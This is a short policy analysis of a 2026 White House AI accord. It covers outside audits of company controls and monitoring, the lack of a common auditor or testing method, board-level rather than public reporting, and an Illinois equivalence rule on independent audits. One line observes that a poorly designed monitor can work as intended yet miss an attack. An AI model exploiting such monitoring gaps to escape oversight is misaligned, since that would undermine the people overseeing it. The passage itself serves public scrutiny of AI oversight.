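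Under the White House Accord, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The controls are supposed to monitor models during training and deployment, so the auditor would have to look at particular training runs and deployments to judge this properly. But a badly designed monitor can operate as intended and still miss an attack. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They promised reports to a committee of each company's board, not to the public.

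Federal policy could still change what auditors have to do. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a federal task force, announced on 4 October, that will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Illinois would let a developer follow a federal law or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if the federal rules also required independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The current Accord would probably not qualify, because it doesn't require incident reporting.
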